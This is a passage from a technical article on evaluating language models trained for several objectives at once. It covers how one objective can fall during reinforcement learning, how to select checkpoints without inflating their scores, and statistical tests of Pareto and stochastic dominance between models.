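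When missing a regression would be worse than investigating a false one, as with many safety tests, a developer can use the uncorrected 5 per cent level as a screen and then use new questions to retest whatever it flags. With 20 unchanged metrics, the screen will raise one false alarm on average, and the retest has only a 5 per cent chance of flagging a given false alarm again. The retest also gives a fairer estimate of the loss, because luck tends to exaggerate the changes that stand out in a screen. Kaplan screened seven kinds of behaviour, chose the two with the clearest shifts and wrote new questions for them. The drop on self-interest was about 18 points in the screen and 12 in the retest.

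## Following each objective during training

Comparing a model's scores only before and after training can miss a loss in between. In one experiment, reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, from 2 per cent to about 50 per cent early in the run. Accuracy then fell by 14 points, to 36 per cent, while the answers became clearer and shorter.

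*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) calls this pattern cross-objective interference. Lu and Jiang ran the experiment to find out how common it is and whether some ways of combining objectives avoid it.

### When a fall counts as interference

Under their definition, an objective suffers interference if it meets two conditions. It must fall far enough from its peak,

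$$\text{peak} - \text{later score} > \max(\text{noise floor},\; 0.15 \times \text{range})$$

and at least one other objective must improve after that peak. The range is the highest score in the run minus the lowest. The noise floor is the median absolute deviation of the changes between successive evaluations, which is roughly the size of a typical jump. In the example, accuracy ranged from 2 to 50 per cent, so a fall had to exceed 7.2 points, and 14 points was easily enough.

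Lu and Jiang chose the 15 per cent threshold after looking at their results. When they trained the model for accuracy alone, it lost at most 11 per cent of its accuracy range, while runs with several objectives lost 23 to 45 per cent. Any threshold between 11 and 23 per cent would have sorted those runs the same way. The choice matters more on other models, because the range depends on where the model started. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B began at 48 per cent accuracy, so its range was much narrower. When Lu and Jiang trained it with PAMA, He and Maghsudi's method, accuracy fell by 4 points and little else changed, yet this counted as interference. For the base model, the same 4 points would have been 8 per cent of the range and wouldn't have counted. If an objective starts at its best score and only declines, the fall is the entire range, so it always exceeds the threshold.

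The noise floor is also too low to rule out random error. Suppose the true score on an objective never changes, but each of 60 evaluations has an independent random error with standard deviation σ. The best score will be about 2.3σ above the average. The noise floor will be about 1σ, and 15 per cent of the range about 0.7σ, so noise alone will usually meet the first condition. This may be why the definition also flagged a run in which the model never learned the task. A minimum fall in points, set before training, would be a useful extra condition.

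### What the runs lost

The main experiments used MATH-500, with 300 problems for training and 100 for testing. Lu and Jiang tested the model every five steps on three objectives. An answer was accurate if its final result matched the key, and clear if it gave a result and showed step-by-step structure, such as numbered steps. It was concise if it was shorter than the average of all the answers the model had written so far in training. These are the results for the base model, averaged over three training seeds:

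| Rewarded for | Accuracy, steps 20–40 | Best accuracy | Final accuracy | Fall from best | Final clarity | Final length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 50.6 | 59 | 53.5 | 5.9 | 89.3 | 505 |
| All three, equal weights | 46.5 | 50 | 35.9 | 14.1 | 99.2 | 113 |
| All three, Dynamic | 45.7 | 50 | 36.1 | 13.5 | 99.4 | 112 |
| All three, COVER | 46.6 | 51 | 35.3 | 15.7 | 99.6 | 120 |

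Dynamic and COVER, Lu and Jiang's own method, both adjust the weights during training. The accuracy-only runs serve as the control because reinforcement learning can be unstable even with one objective. Accuracy fell less than half as much in those runs as in the runs with three objectives, so most of the loss came from training on all three.

The table somewhat exaggerates the falls in accuracy, because it compares the best single evaluation, which was partly luck, with an average of the last five. A fairer comparison is between the average over steps 20–40 and the final average. On that basis, accuracy fell by 10.6 points with equal weights but rose by 2.9 when accuracy was the only objective, so there is still evidence of interference in this model.

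In the table, the model trained on accuracy alone already gave clear answers 89 per cent of the time. Adding the other two objectives raised clarity by 10 points and lowered accuracy by nearly 18. The larger gain was in brevity, with answers less than a quarter as long.

Some of this conflict may come from how Lu and Jiang defined conciseness. An answer has to be shorter than an average that falls as the answers get shorter, so the reward always favours further shortening. With a fixed limit of 300 tokens, an answer of 250 would earn the full reward and have no reason to shrink further. The same definition shortened summaries on XSum, a test of summarising news articles, from 44 tokens to about 4, and the share of the reference summary that they covered fell from 24 to 5 per cent. On MBPP, programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19 and the pass rate fell from 56.5 to 42.4 per cent. Lu and Jiang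 report no MATH-500 run that rewarded accuracy and clarity without conciseness, which would have shown how much of the loss was due to brevity.

The experiments tested COVER and nine existing ways of combining objectives on each of three models, making 30 runs. Five of the existing methods combine the rewards, for example with fixed weights or with weights that rise when an objective misses a target. The other four combine the gradients, meaning the changes to the model that would improve each objective. Nineteen of the runs met the definition of interference, and accuracy was the objective that fell every time. Eighteen of these were on the two Qwen2.5 models, and the other used equal weighting on Qwen3-1.7B.

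The starting model therefore seems to matter more than the method. Larger models showed the same contrast. Accuracy fell from 67 to 51 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B and from 74 to 51 on Ministral-8B, but rose from 31 to 80 on Qwen3-8B. The Qwen3-8B answers also got shorter, but only to about 650 tokens, compared with about 100 for the others. Lu and Jiang offer a mathematical account of why models differ, but testing it on a modern language model would take too much computation.

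Conclusions about any one method are less certain, because each of the 30 was a single run. Lu and Jiang repeated the comparison with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a popular algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. The Qwen2.5 models again had nearly all the interference. On Qwen3-1.7B, one method again failed, but this time it was not equal weighting. (The paper counts 21 cases, although its results for the three models add up to 20.) *Why2Speak* (2026) found that results varied more between training runs than between reward objectives, and recommended treating the run as the unit of comparison.

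In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) report a similar rise and fall. They used GRPO to train a model to solve mathematics problems correctly within a length limit, and the reward for correctness began to decline after about 400 steps. GRPO adds the rewards together and then rescales the total within each group of answers to a prompt. If a group has two answers and one meets neither goal, the other gets the same training signal whether it meets one goal or both. Correctness kept rising when Liu and colleagues rescaled each reward separately before adding them, so the decline under GRPO came at least partly from the algorithm.

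### Why an objective falls while the total rises

Training raises the combined score, but the score on one objective can still fall if the answers that score well overall tend to do badly on that objective. Lu and Jiang state this relationship precisely in what they call a covariance law.

For one prompt, let *p*(*y*) be the probability that the model writes answer *y*, *r*(*y*) the answer's reward on the objective of interest, and *s*(*y*) its combined score. An idealised update raises the average combined score while paying a penalty for moving away from the current model. The best such update multiplies each probability by $e^{\eta s(y)}$, where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. When η is small, $e^{\eta s}$ is close to 1 + η*s*, which gives

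$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \approx p(y)\,\big[1 + \eta\,(s(y) - \bar s)\big]$$

where $\bar s$ is the average combined score. Answers with above-average scores become more likely, and the rest become less likely. To find the new average reward, multiply both sides by *r*(*y*) and add up over all the answers:

$$\bar r_{\text{new}} - \bar r \;\approx\; \eta\,\big(\overline{rs} - \bar r\,\bar s\big) \;=\; \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r, s)$$

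When answers with a high reward on this objective also tend to have a high combined score, the covariance is positive and the objective rises. When the covariance is negative, the objective falls. With many prompts, the average covariance across prompts determines whether the objective rises or falls.

Suppose a model writes one of two answers to a problem, each half the time. One shows its working and is right, and the other is short and wrong:

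| Answer | Accuracy | Brevity | Score, equal weights | Score, 0.6 on brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With working | 1 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Short | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

For two answers, the covariance is the product of their probabilities, the difference in reward and the difference in combined score:

$$\text{equal weights: } 0.5 \times 0.5 \times (1-0) \times (0.60-0.50) = +0.025$$

$$\text{0.6 on brevity: } 0.5 \times 0.5 \times (1-0) \times (0.52-0.60) = -0.02$$

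With equal weights, an update with a step size of 1 raises accuracy from 50 to 52.5 per cent. With a weight of 0.6 on brevity, it lowers accuracy to 48 per cent. Accuracy starts to fall when the weight on brevity passes 5/9, or about 0.56, so a small change in the weights can reverse the result. If training continues with the 0.6 weight, accuracy drops to about 2 per cent after 50 steps. By then the covariance is only −0.001, because the model almost never writes the right answer. A covariance near zero can therefore mean that training isn't harming an objective or that performance on it is already so low that it can't fall much further.

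The covariance can also change sign during a run, because it depends on the answers the model currently writes. In the MATH-500 experiment, the base model's answers initially averaged 989 tokens, close to the limit of 1,024, so many were probably cut off before they reached a result. Shorter answers may have been more likely to be right at that stage. When Lu and Jiang rewarded conciseness alone, accuracy rose from 2 to about 15 per cent by step 10, then fell to zero as the answers shrank to two tokens.

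### The covariance as a warning

In practice, a negative covariance did not reliably predict a fall in an objective's score. The covariance worked best as a warning on IFEval, where "helpfulness" was a word count capped at 150 and so conflicted directly with conciseness. There, the covariance for helpfulness was negative on 42 per cent of prompts, and helpfulness fell by 4 points. On MATH-500, the covariance for accuracy was negative on fewer than 1 per cent of prompts, yet accuracy fell from 50 per cent to 36 per cent. The covariance for XSum coverage was negative on only 2 per cent of prompts. On a safety dataset, the average covariance for helpfulness was slightly negative, but the helpfulness score rose from 39 to 72.

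Lu and Jiang attribute the missed declines to the law covering only a single update. This can't be the whole explanation, because a series of small rises doesn't add up to a fall. The idealised update also treats every prompt separately, whereas a real update changes weights that all prompts share. Learning to be brief on one problem can therefore shorten the answers to others. The covariances also came from training prompts, while the falls appeared on test prompts.

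Other early warning signs have similar problems. Researchers often look for conflict by checking whether the gradients of two objectives point in opposite directions, but in Lu and Jiang's runs the gradients mostly did not. *One Step, One Lead* (2026) gave a model a small update on mathematics and then one on chat, and tested which measurements predicted the damage to mathematics. Two measures taken at a single point had correlations of about −0.2 with the damage. A measure that followed the model across both steps had a correlation of 0.40, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.05 to 0.69. These signs may help to explain a decline, but a developer still has to test the model's performance on the objective directly.

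### What COVER recovers

COVER (covariance-floor enforced reweighting) keeps a running average of each objective's covariance with the training signal and raises the objective's weight whenever that average is below a target. It never lowers a weight, although raising one reduces the others' share.

The paper's comparison of all ten methods makes COVER look very effective. On the base model, accuracy fell by 4 points from its peak with COVER and by 14 with equal weights. But these were single runs. Over three seeds, COVER with its default target lost 15.7 points, slightly more than equal weights did. Raising the target for accuracy helped:

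| Target for accuracy | Accuracy's final share of the weights | Final accuracy | Fall from best | Conciseness | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 33% | 35.8 | 14.9 | 95.9 | 116 |
| 0.15 (default) | 38% | 35.1 | 16.5 | 97.9 | 106 |
| 0.20 | 46% | 38.9 | 12.8 | 94.6 | 118 |
| 0.40 | 74% | 43.5 | 10.1 | 85.9 | 189 |

At the highest target, COVER raised accuracy by nearly 8 of the 18 points that separate equal weights from accuracy-only training, but lowered conciseness by 10 points. Lu and Jiang acknowledge that the method protects one objective at the expense of another. The covariance for accuracy was usually between 0.05 and 0.16, so it never reached a target of 0.20 or more, and COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step. A schedule that moved weight to accuracy at the same pace, without measuring anything, might have done as well, but Lu and Jiang did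 not test one on MATH-500.

COVER did less well in other settings. It reduced the fall on MBPP from 14.1 points to 9.0, again with less concise answers, but it didn't prevent the collapse on XSum, where coverage halved within ten steps. On Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy with the target of 0.40 had fallen 49 points from its peak by step 210, compared with 36 points for equal weights and 19 for a target of 0.10.

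### What to record during a run

Developers can catch objectives that improve and then decline if they test every objective at regular intervals on the same held-out prompts and plot each one separately. They should plot the training reward separately too, because an over-optimised reward model can keep giving higher scores while quality falls. The plots should also include objectives outside the reward. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) trained a model on multi-turn coding tasks and rewarded it for the whole attempt. This reward rose by 0.331, while a separate score for the quality of each step gradually fell by 0.097.

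For each objective, the report should give the peak score minus the final score, averaging the same number of evaluations at both points. The scores fluctuate, so they need some smoothing. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) found that every reward it tracked swung widely and that objectives levelled off at different times, and it used a 10-step window. Too wide a window will flatten a short peak, so the unsmoothed scores are worth keeping. Repeated runs with different seeds show whether the fall from the peak is typical. On Qwen2.5-7B with equal weights, final accuracy averaged 30 per cent over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 21 points.

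Researchers should record answer length in tokens as well as any brevity score. In the MATH-500 runs with equal weights, the conciseness score fell from 100 to 97 per cent while the answers became almost nine times shorter. Every answer counted as concise at the start because there was no average yet to compare it with, so the score could only stay level or fall.

The covariances take little extra computing because training already produces the answers and rewards used to calculate them. Each covariance should appear beside the objective's average reward and the variance of its reward across answers to the same prompt. If the covariance and the variance are both near zero, the answers are nearly all good or nearly all bad on that objective, and the average reward shows which is the case.

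### Choosing a checkpoint without inflating its score

Once the curves show a peak, a developer may reasonably want to release the model from that point. But its score there is too high to report, because the checkpoint was chosen partly for its luck on those particular questions. In *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), picking the best checkpoint instead of using a fixed training length for every method added 1.7 to 2.0 points on average. Some of that gain may be real, since a model can be better before the end of a run. Picking a different checkpoint for each benchmark added another half a point. This is especially misleading with several objectives, because the resulting scores combine the accuracy of one model with the brevity of another, and no single model has both.

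Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, chose checkpoints by accuracy on about 300 validation examples and tested them on new questions. Over 60 mathematics runs, the chosen checkpoints beat the last ones by only 0.01 points on average (95 per cent interval −0.33 to +0.35), although the best and worst checkpoints in a run typically differed by 3.5 points. Choosing by how well the model predicted the reference answers was 0.7 points worse than keeping the last checkpoint. These were short runs of supervised fine-tuning, and selection could help more when accuracy has fallen by 10 points since its peak.

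The safest procedure is to choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and report its scores on another. If there are too few prompts for two sets, the evaluator can repeatedly split them in half, choose a checkpoint on one half and score it on the other. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) did this 200 times and kept the checkpoint that won most often.

The scorer used to select a checkpoint should also be one that wasn't used in training. *PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meaning, used a fixed selection rule and generated new questions for choosing the checkpoint, separate from both the training data and the final benchmarks. However, it scored the answers with the same judge that had supplied the training reward, so the rule could favour a checkpoint that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

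## Checking whether one model is better on every objective

A new model is clearly better than the old one if it improves on at least one objective and is worse on none. Developers then don't have to decide how much harmlessness to give up for a higher reasoning score. Noisy scores make it hard to establish that a model meets this standard, and each added objective makes it harder.

### The definition

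Write *a* and *b* for the score vectors of two models, with every metric turned round where necessary so that higher is better. There are three versions of dominance:

$$\begin{aligned} a \text{ weakly dominates } b: &\quad a_i \ge b_i \text{ for every objective } i \\ a \text{ dominates } b: &\quad \text{the same, and } a_j > b_j \text{ for at least one } j \\ a \text{ strictly dominates } b: &\quad a_i > b_i \text{ for every objective } i \end{aligned}$$

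Suppose the old model scores 70 on helpfulness and 80 on harmlessness:

| New model | Weakly dominates | Dominates | Strictly dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 80 | Yes | No | No |
| 72, 80 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 72, 81 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 75, 79 | No | No | No |

Neither the last model nor the old one weakly dominates the other, so they are what *Difficulties of the NSGA-II with the Many-Objective LeadingOnes Problem* (2024) calls incomparable. "Pareto dominance" usually means the middle version, as in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), which compares language models on accuracy and efficiency.

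The definition of dominance ignores the size of the differences. If one model leads another by 20 points on nine objectives and trails by 0.1 on the tenth, it doesn't dominate. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) uses this to show how hard it can be to identify a Pareto front from noisy comparisons. The paper takes a model that trails the leader on every objective and gives that model a tiny advantage on one. The leader then no longer dominates it, and the smaller the advantage, the harder it is to detect.

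### A test for measured scores

Exact dominance is nearly impossible to show when some objective hasn't changed, because noise will put the new model's score below the old one's about half the time. The usual solution is to allow a small margin on each objective, as in the non-inferiority test for a single metric:

1. Before testing, list the objectives, choose a margin for each and, if possible, name the objective that should improve.
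2. Calculate the change on each objective and its 95 per cent confidence interval, comparing the two models question by question.
3. Check that the lower end of every interval is above minus the margin.
4. Check that the lower end of at least one interval is above zero.

Step 3 needs no correction for multiple tests, however many objectives there are. Suppose the new model really is worse than the margin allows on reasoning. It can pass step 3 by mistake only if it passes the reasoning test, and the chance of that is at most 2.5 per cent. Adding more tests that it must also pass can't raise that chance:

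$$P(\text{passes every test}) \le P(\text{passes the reasoning test}) \le 2.5\%$$

Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, and *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (2026) cites Berger (1982) for its validity. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) applies the test to image generators, counting a generator as non-inferior only if it clears the margin on each of two benchmarks.

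Step 4 is different because the model needs to succeed on only one objective. If a model is unchanged on ten independent objectives, the chance that at least one interval lies entirely above zero is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22 per cent. The developer can either name one objective in advance and test only that one for improvement, or apply a Bonferroni or Holm correction, as *Sample size estimation using a latent variable model* advises for medical trials that need a success on any one of several outcomes. Steps 3 and 4 don't need a further correction between them, since the model has to pass both.

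The BATCH trial is a medical example of naming the objective. It tested whether a biomarker could guide how long children in hospital stay on antibiotics. Under the trial's plan, which appears in *Biomarker-guided duration of antibiotic treatment in children*, the biomarker succeeds only if safety is non-inferior and the time on intravenous antibiotics falls. Because both tests have to succeed, the plan makes no correction for multiple testing.

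Here is an invented example for a language model, with a margin of 1 point on each objective:

| Objective | Change | Lower end | No worse than the margin? | Improved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +3.0 ± 1.2 | +1.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Harmlessness | +0.5 ± 0.9 | −0.4 | Yes | Not shown |
| Reasoning | +0.2 ± 1.5 | −1.3 | Not shown | Not shown |

All three scores went up, so the new model dominates on the point estimates. But the interval for reasoning reaches −1.3, so the data can't rule out a loss larger than the margin and don't support the claim. The developer hasn't found a regression either, since the best estimate is a slight gain. Helpfulness improved and harmlessness held up, but the reasoning test was too small. If reasoning is unchanged, the new model would pass a test of this size only 26 per cent of the time. Raising that to 80 per cent would take about 4.6 times as many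 questions.

Published claims that one model is better on every objective often rest on weaker evidence than they need. He and Maghsudi trained GPT-2 to write text with positive sentiment and a suitable length, and report that their method, PAMA, did better than two alternatives on both. Their evidence is a plot of the rewards during training, with bands for the standard deviation over eight runs. The bands show how much the runs varied, but a test of dominance needs an interval for the difference between methods, preferably from scorers not used in training. He and Maghsudi also prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point, where no small change to the model can improve every objective at once. The proof covers only small changes to that model, so another method could still produce a model that dominates it.

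### The price of requiring every test to pass

The joint test rarely approves a bad model, but it often fails to approve a good one. *Blinded versus unblinded estimation of a correlation coefficient* gives the standard example from medicine, in which a treatment has an 80 per cent chance of passing each of two independent tests and so only a 64 per cent chance of passing both. With ten such tests, the chance of passing all of them is 11 per cent. Each test would need about twice as many questions to bring that chance back to 80 per cent. The problem is smaller when the results tend to rise and fall together.

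*Efficacy assessment in trials of complex and rare diseases* calls this burden "punitive" and suggests, among other things, a more lenient threshold for each outcome. That would be risky here. The joint test's false-approval rate is far below 2.5 per cent when a model is at the margin on several independent objectives, but it reaches 2.5 per cent when the model is at the margin on one and comfortably ahead on the rest. A model with a large gain in safety and a hidden loss in reasoning is in the second situation, so a more lenient threshold would increase false approvals in the case that evaluators worry about. More powerful tests exist, but *The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* notes that they can give counterintuitive results. A model could fail such a test and then pass it with slightly worse scores.

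A developer who chooses among several candidates again needs to correct for multiple testing. If the developer tests 20 checkpoints and releases any that passes, each checkpoint is another chance for a false approval. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes Pareto testing, which uses separate data to find the settings that seem to lie on the Pareto front and then tests only those, so the correction has to cover fewer tests.

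### Counting resamples in which one model dominates

The bootstrap gives a more direct answer. The evaluator draws a new test of the same size from the existing questions, with replacement, so some questions appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator then recalculates both models' score vectors on this same draw, records whether the new model dominates, and repeats the whole process perhaps 10,000 times.

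If the three objectives in the example use separate questions, the new model would dominate in about 52 per cent of resamples, so there is little support for exact dominance even though all three scores rose. It would be no more than 1 point worse on any objective in about 94 per cent of resamples. This agrees with the joint test, which the new model fails because the test requires roughly 97.5 per cent on each objective and reasoning alone reaches only 94 per cent.

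When the same answers are scored on several objectives, the evaluator has to resample the questions jointly. Suppose harmlessness and helpfulness each improve in 70 per cent of resamples. Both improve together in 49 per cent if they are independent, but the share could be anywhere from 40 to 70 per cent. A share of 40 per cent would mean that the questions that favour the new model on one objective count against it on the other. *Standardizing Longitudinal Radiology Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (2026) resamples jointly and reports the share of wins for each metric. Measuring dominance would also require counting the resamples in which the same model wins on every metric.

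The share is not the probability that the new model truly dominates. If reasoning is unchanged, the share of resamples in which it improves is as likely to be 10 per cent as 90 per cent, however many questions there are. Setting a margin resolves this. The name "probability of dominance" can also mislead, because *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) uses it for the chance that a method beats all the others on a single score.

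### Why dominance becomes rare

Suppose two models have independent random scores on *m* objectives. Each objective is a coin toss, and one model dominates only if it wins every toss:

$$P(\text{either model dominates}) = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^m$$

The same reasoning extends to ten models, where one can calculate how many would be undominated on average:

| Objectives | Chance that one of two models dominates | Undominated models out of ten |
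|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2.9 |
| 5 | 6% | 8.1 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 9.9 |

With ten independent objectives, nearly every model is undominated, so a developer who advertises this about a model gives almost no information about its quality. Even a new model with a 90 per cent chance of beating the old one on any given objective has only a 35 per cent chance of dominating it.

Real objectives are rarely independent. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021) reports that dominance is more likely when objectives are positively correlated and less likely when negatively correlated. Ten tests that mostly follow general capability, as many that Ren and colleagues examined do, behave more like two or three objectives. Scores for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones may be negatively correlated, which would make dominance rarer than the table suggests.

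One way to compare fewer things is to group the objectives. If ten objectives become three group averages, the chance that one of two random models dominates the other rises from 0.2 to 25 per cent. Averaging assumes that points within a group are interchangeable, so that a gain in algebra makes up for a loss in geometry.

Tolerances, such as the 1-point margin, keep the objectives separate but allow small losses, even on many objectives at once. A model that loses 0.9 points on nine objectives and gains 2 on the tenth can pass if the test is large enough. Losses can also add up across versions, since two successive updates can each pass while losing almost 1 point on the same objective, leaving the final model almost 2 points worse than the original.

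Weighting the objectives always produces a winner, but someone has to know how much each objective is worth. Using a range of weights requires less knowledge. If a new model gains 3 points of helpfulness and loses 0.5 points of reasoning, it scores higher overall for any weight on reasoning below about 86 per cent. Most users could agree that the new model is better without agreeing on the exact weight.

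### Splitting and merging objectives

The number of objectives is partly a choice, and it can change whether a model counts as better on every objective. The gain of 0.2 points in reasoning from the worked example might be the average of +2.4 in mathematics, +0.6 in science and −2.4 in programming. Reasoning improves when counted as one objective, but counting the three subjects separately shows a loss in programming well beyond the margin. In a real case, Sun and colleagues trained a model whose average on general tests fell by less than 1 point while its programming score fell by much more.

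Splitting an objective also makes the estimate for each part noisier. If each of the three subjects has a third of the questions, its interval widens from ±1.5 to about ±2.6 points. The new model would then have to gain more than 1.6 points in every subject to show that it had lost no more than 1. Unless questions are added, any model will fail this check if the objective is split finely enough.

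Adding an objective can end one model's dominance over another, but can't create dominance unless the models were tied on every other objective. Developers therefore have a reason to merge or drop objectives when they want to claim that their model dominates, and to split them when they want to show that a rival doesn't dominate theirs. Adding a second test that always gives the same scores as the first doesn't affect dominance, though it would double the weight of that ability in an average.

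An average also depends on which metrics it includes. *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (2026) compared five small models and resampled the benchmarks to see how much the ranking depended on them. TGTree had the highest average in 52 per cent of resamples and its nearest rival in 42 per cent. Without the BoolQ benchmark, TGTree led in 27 per cent and the rival in 67 per cent. The best protection is to fix the list of metrics before testing and to keep two abilities separate whenever some users would depend on one and not the other.

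*Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) split a sentence-completion benchmark into ten kinds of activity and used a pooled test to check whether a larger model beat a smaller one on at least one of them. As the paper notes, a positive result from such a test doesn't show which kind.

### Comparing whole distributions of scores

The comparisons so far use average scores, which can hide rare but serious failures. Stochastic dominance compares the models' whole distributions of scores. One model has first-order dominance over another if, for every threshold, the share of its answers that score at or below the threshold is no larger than the other's. This means that when each model's answers are sorted from worst to best, the dominant model's answer at every rank is at least as good as the other's.

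Second-order dominance asks for less. For every share of the answers, counting from the worst, the average score must be at least as high. Here are four invented answers from each of two models, sorted by harmlessness:

| | Old | New | Old, running total | New, running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Second worst | 6 | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Second best | 8 | 7 | 16 | 18 |
| Best | 8 | 7 | 24 | 25 |

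The new model lacks first-order dominance over the old model because its two best answers are worse than the old model's, but it has second-order dominance because its running total is always higher. Anyone who cares more about avoiding bad answers than getting excellent ones should therefore prefer the new model.

Exact dominance at every point is again too much to ask of noisy data, so researchers use a violation ratio. With *Q* for the sorted scores, the ratio for first-order dominance is

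$$\varepsilon = \frac{\text{sum of } (Q_{\text{old}} - Q_{\text{new}})^2 \text{ where the new model is worse}}{\text{sum of } (Q_{\text{old}} - Q_{\text{new}})^2 \text{ everywhere}}$$

It is 0 if the new model dominates and 1 if the old one does. In the table it is 2/11, or 0.18. Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, tried limits of 0.08, 0.25 and 0.4. The new model would meet the limits of 0.25 and 0.4 but not 0.08.

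Nitsure and colleagues, at IBM, ranked 12 models on 5,000 instructions with eight automatic metrics. Flan-T5 came close to last by stochastic dominance but sixth by mean win rate, which leaderboards often use and which ignores how bad the losses are. Their second-order dominance rankings had a rank correlation of 0.70 to 0.75 with a ranking based on ChatGPT's judgments. However, they first combined the eight metrics into one score for each answer, so the test compared whole distributions of that score and did not require a model to be better on every objective. In a separate toxicity test on five models, Falcon 40B came fourth when only the models' text was scored and second when the prompts were included.

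Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues (2024), in *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking*, compare models without combining the metrics into one score. Under their definition, one model dominates another if their answers can be paired so that its answer is at least as good on every metric in every pair. This can reveal differences that testing each metric separately would miss. Suppose half of the old model's answers are both accurate and safe and the other half are neither, while half of the new model's answers are accurate but unsafe and the other half are safe but inaccurate. Both models are 50 per cent accurate and 50 per cent safe, but the new one never gives an answer that is both. Rioux and colleagues test each pair of models for approximate dominance and use the results to rank them. On 12 models and nine metrics, their ranking agreed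 with the ChatGPT-based ranking better than those from the two methods that combined the metrics first.

Some developers also use the whole distribution in training. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, argue that limiting the average harm of a model's answers still allows rare catastrophes. They instead require the total improvement across the distribution to reach a set amount, but their measure counts every deterioration as zero. If training lowered the harm score by 2 for 99 per cent of the distribution and raised it by 50 for the worst 1 per cent, the measure would record an improvement of 1.98 and ignore the increase. The paper acknowledges that the measure doesn't certify dominance. An evaluator should calculate the total deterioration separately. Dominance requires this total to be zero, and in the example it is 0.5.

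Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, ran a test with several metrics and a stated significance level. For each of 50 prompts from Wikipedia and Wikinews collections, they compared a human continuation with five from Qwen2.5-7B, each generated with a different method of choosing the next word. Each text received one automatic score, and two of the researchers rated it from 1 to 5 without knowing its source.

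Ratings like these show which text is better but not by how much, since the step from 2 to 3 may matter more than the step from 4 to 5. The test therefore considers every way of combining the three scores into a single value that respects their order and, where possible, the size of differences in the automatic score. One source dominates another if its average value is at least as high under every such combination, so the test avoids choosing weights for the scores. Jansen, Nalenz and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers by Generalized Stochastic Dominance*, had developed this approach for other kinds of machine-learning model.

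Garces Arias and colleagues tested whether any of the five methods dominated the human text, and rejected this for all five at the 5 per cent level. They needed no correction for multiple testing because their conclusion required all five tests to reject. The result is fragile, since it holds only if at most one of the 50 prompts departs from the assumption of random sampling. It also shows only that the human text was not dominated, which is much weaker than showing that it was better on every metric. If six sources had independent random scores on three metrics, each would have a 62 per cent chance of being undominated.

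## Comparing methods that offer a range of trade-offs

Dominance is a way to compare two individual models. Some training methods produce many models, or a single model that users can steer by stating how much each objective matters to them. Such a method has a score vector for every setting, and it may beat another method at some settings and lose at others. Researchers therefore compare whole Pareto fronts, usually by reducing each front to a single number, and the choice of metric can change which method ranks higher.

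The simplest way to offer a range is to train a separate model for each weighting of the rewards, such as 80 per cent harmlessness and 20 per cent helpfulness. This takes a lot of computing. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, used 102 GPU-hours for eleven weightings. Other methods train one expert model per objective and average the experts' parameters in the proportions the user wants. Training one model to follow a stated weighting takes less computing. The weighting is often given as an instruction in the prompt, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *UniARM*, leave the main model unchanged and train a second model, which receives the weighting, to adjust the main model's choice of words. PAMA, the method He and Maghsudi propose, produces only one compromise model, so it has no front to compare.

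### Four measures and what they miss

The most common measure is hypervolume. With two objectives, each setting of a method is a dot on a chart, and the evaluator chooses a reference point below and to the left of all the dots. Each dot forms a rectangle with the reference point at the opposite corner. The hypervolume is the total area these rectangles cover, counting any overlap once. With three or more objectives, it is a volume instead of an area.

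The other measures depend on what the user requested. Write *w* for a stated weighting, with weights that add up to 1, and *J*(*w*) for the scores the method achieves when a user states it. The user's weighted score is then

$$s(w) = w_1 J_1(w) + w_2 J_2(w) + \dots$$

The mean inner product is the average of *s*(*w*) over all the weightings tested. The score of the worst-served preference is the lowest *s*(*w*), and the preference gap is the highest minus the lowest.

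Suppose method A offers two settings, with scores of (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.9), while method B offers only (0.6, 0.6). Method C offers the same two settings as A but swaps them, so a user who cares only about the first objective gets (0.2, 0.9).

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted score, all weight on the first objective | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Weighted score, equal weights | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
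| Weighted score, all weight on the second objective | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Mean inner product | **0.78** | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Worst-served preference | 0.55 | **0.60** | 0.20 |
| Preference gap (smaller is better) | 0.35 | **0** | 0.35 |
| Hypervolume from (0, 0) | 0.32 | **0.36** | 0.32 |

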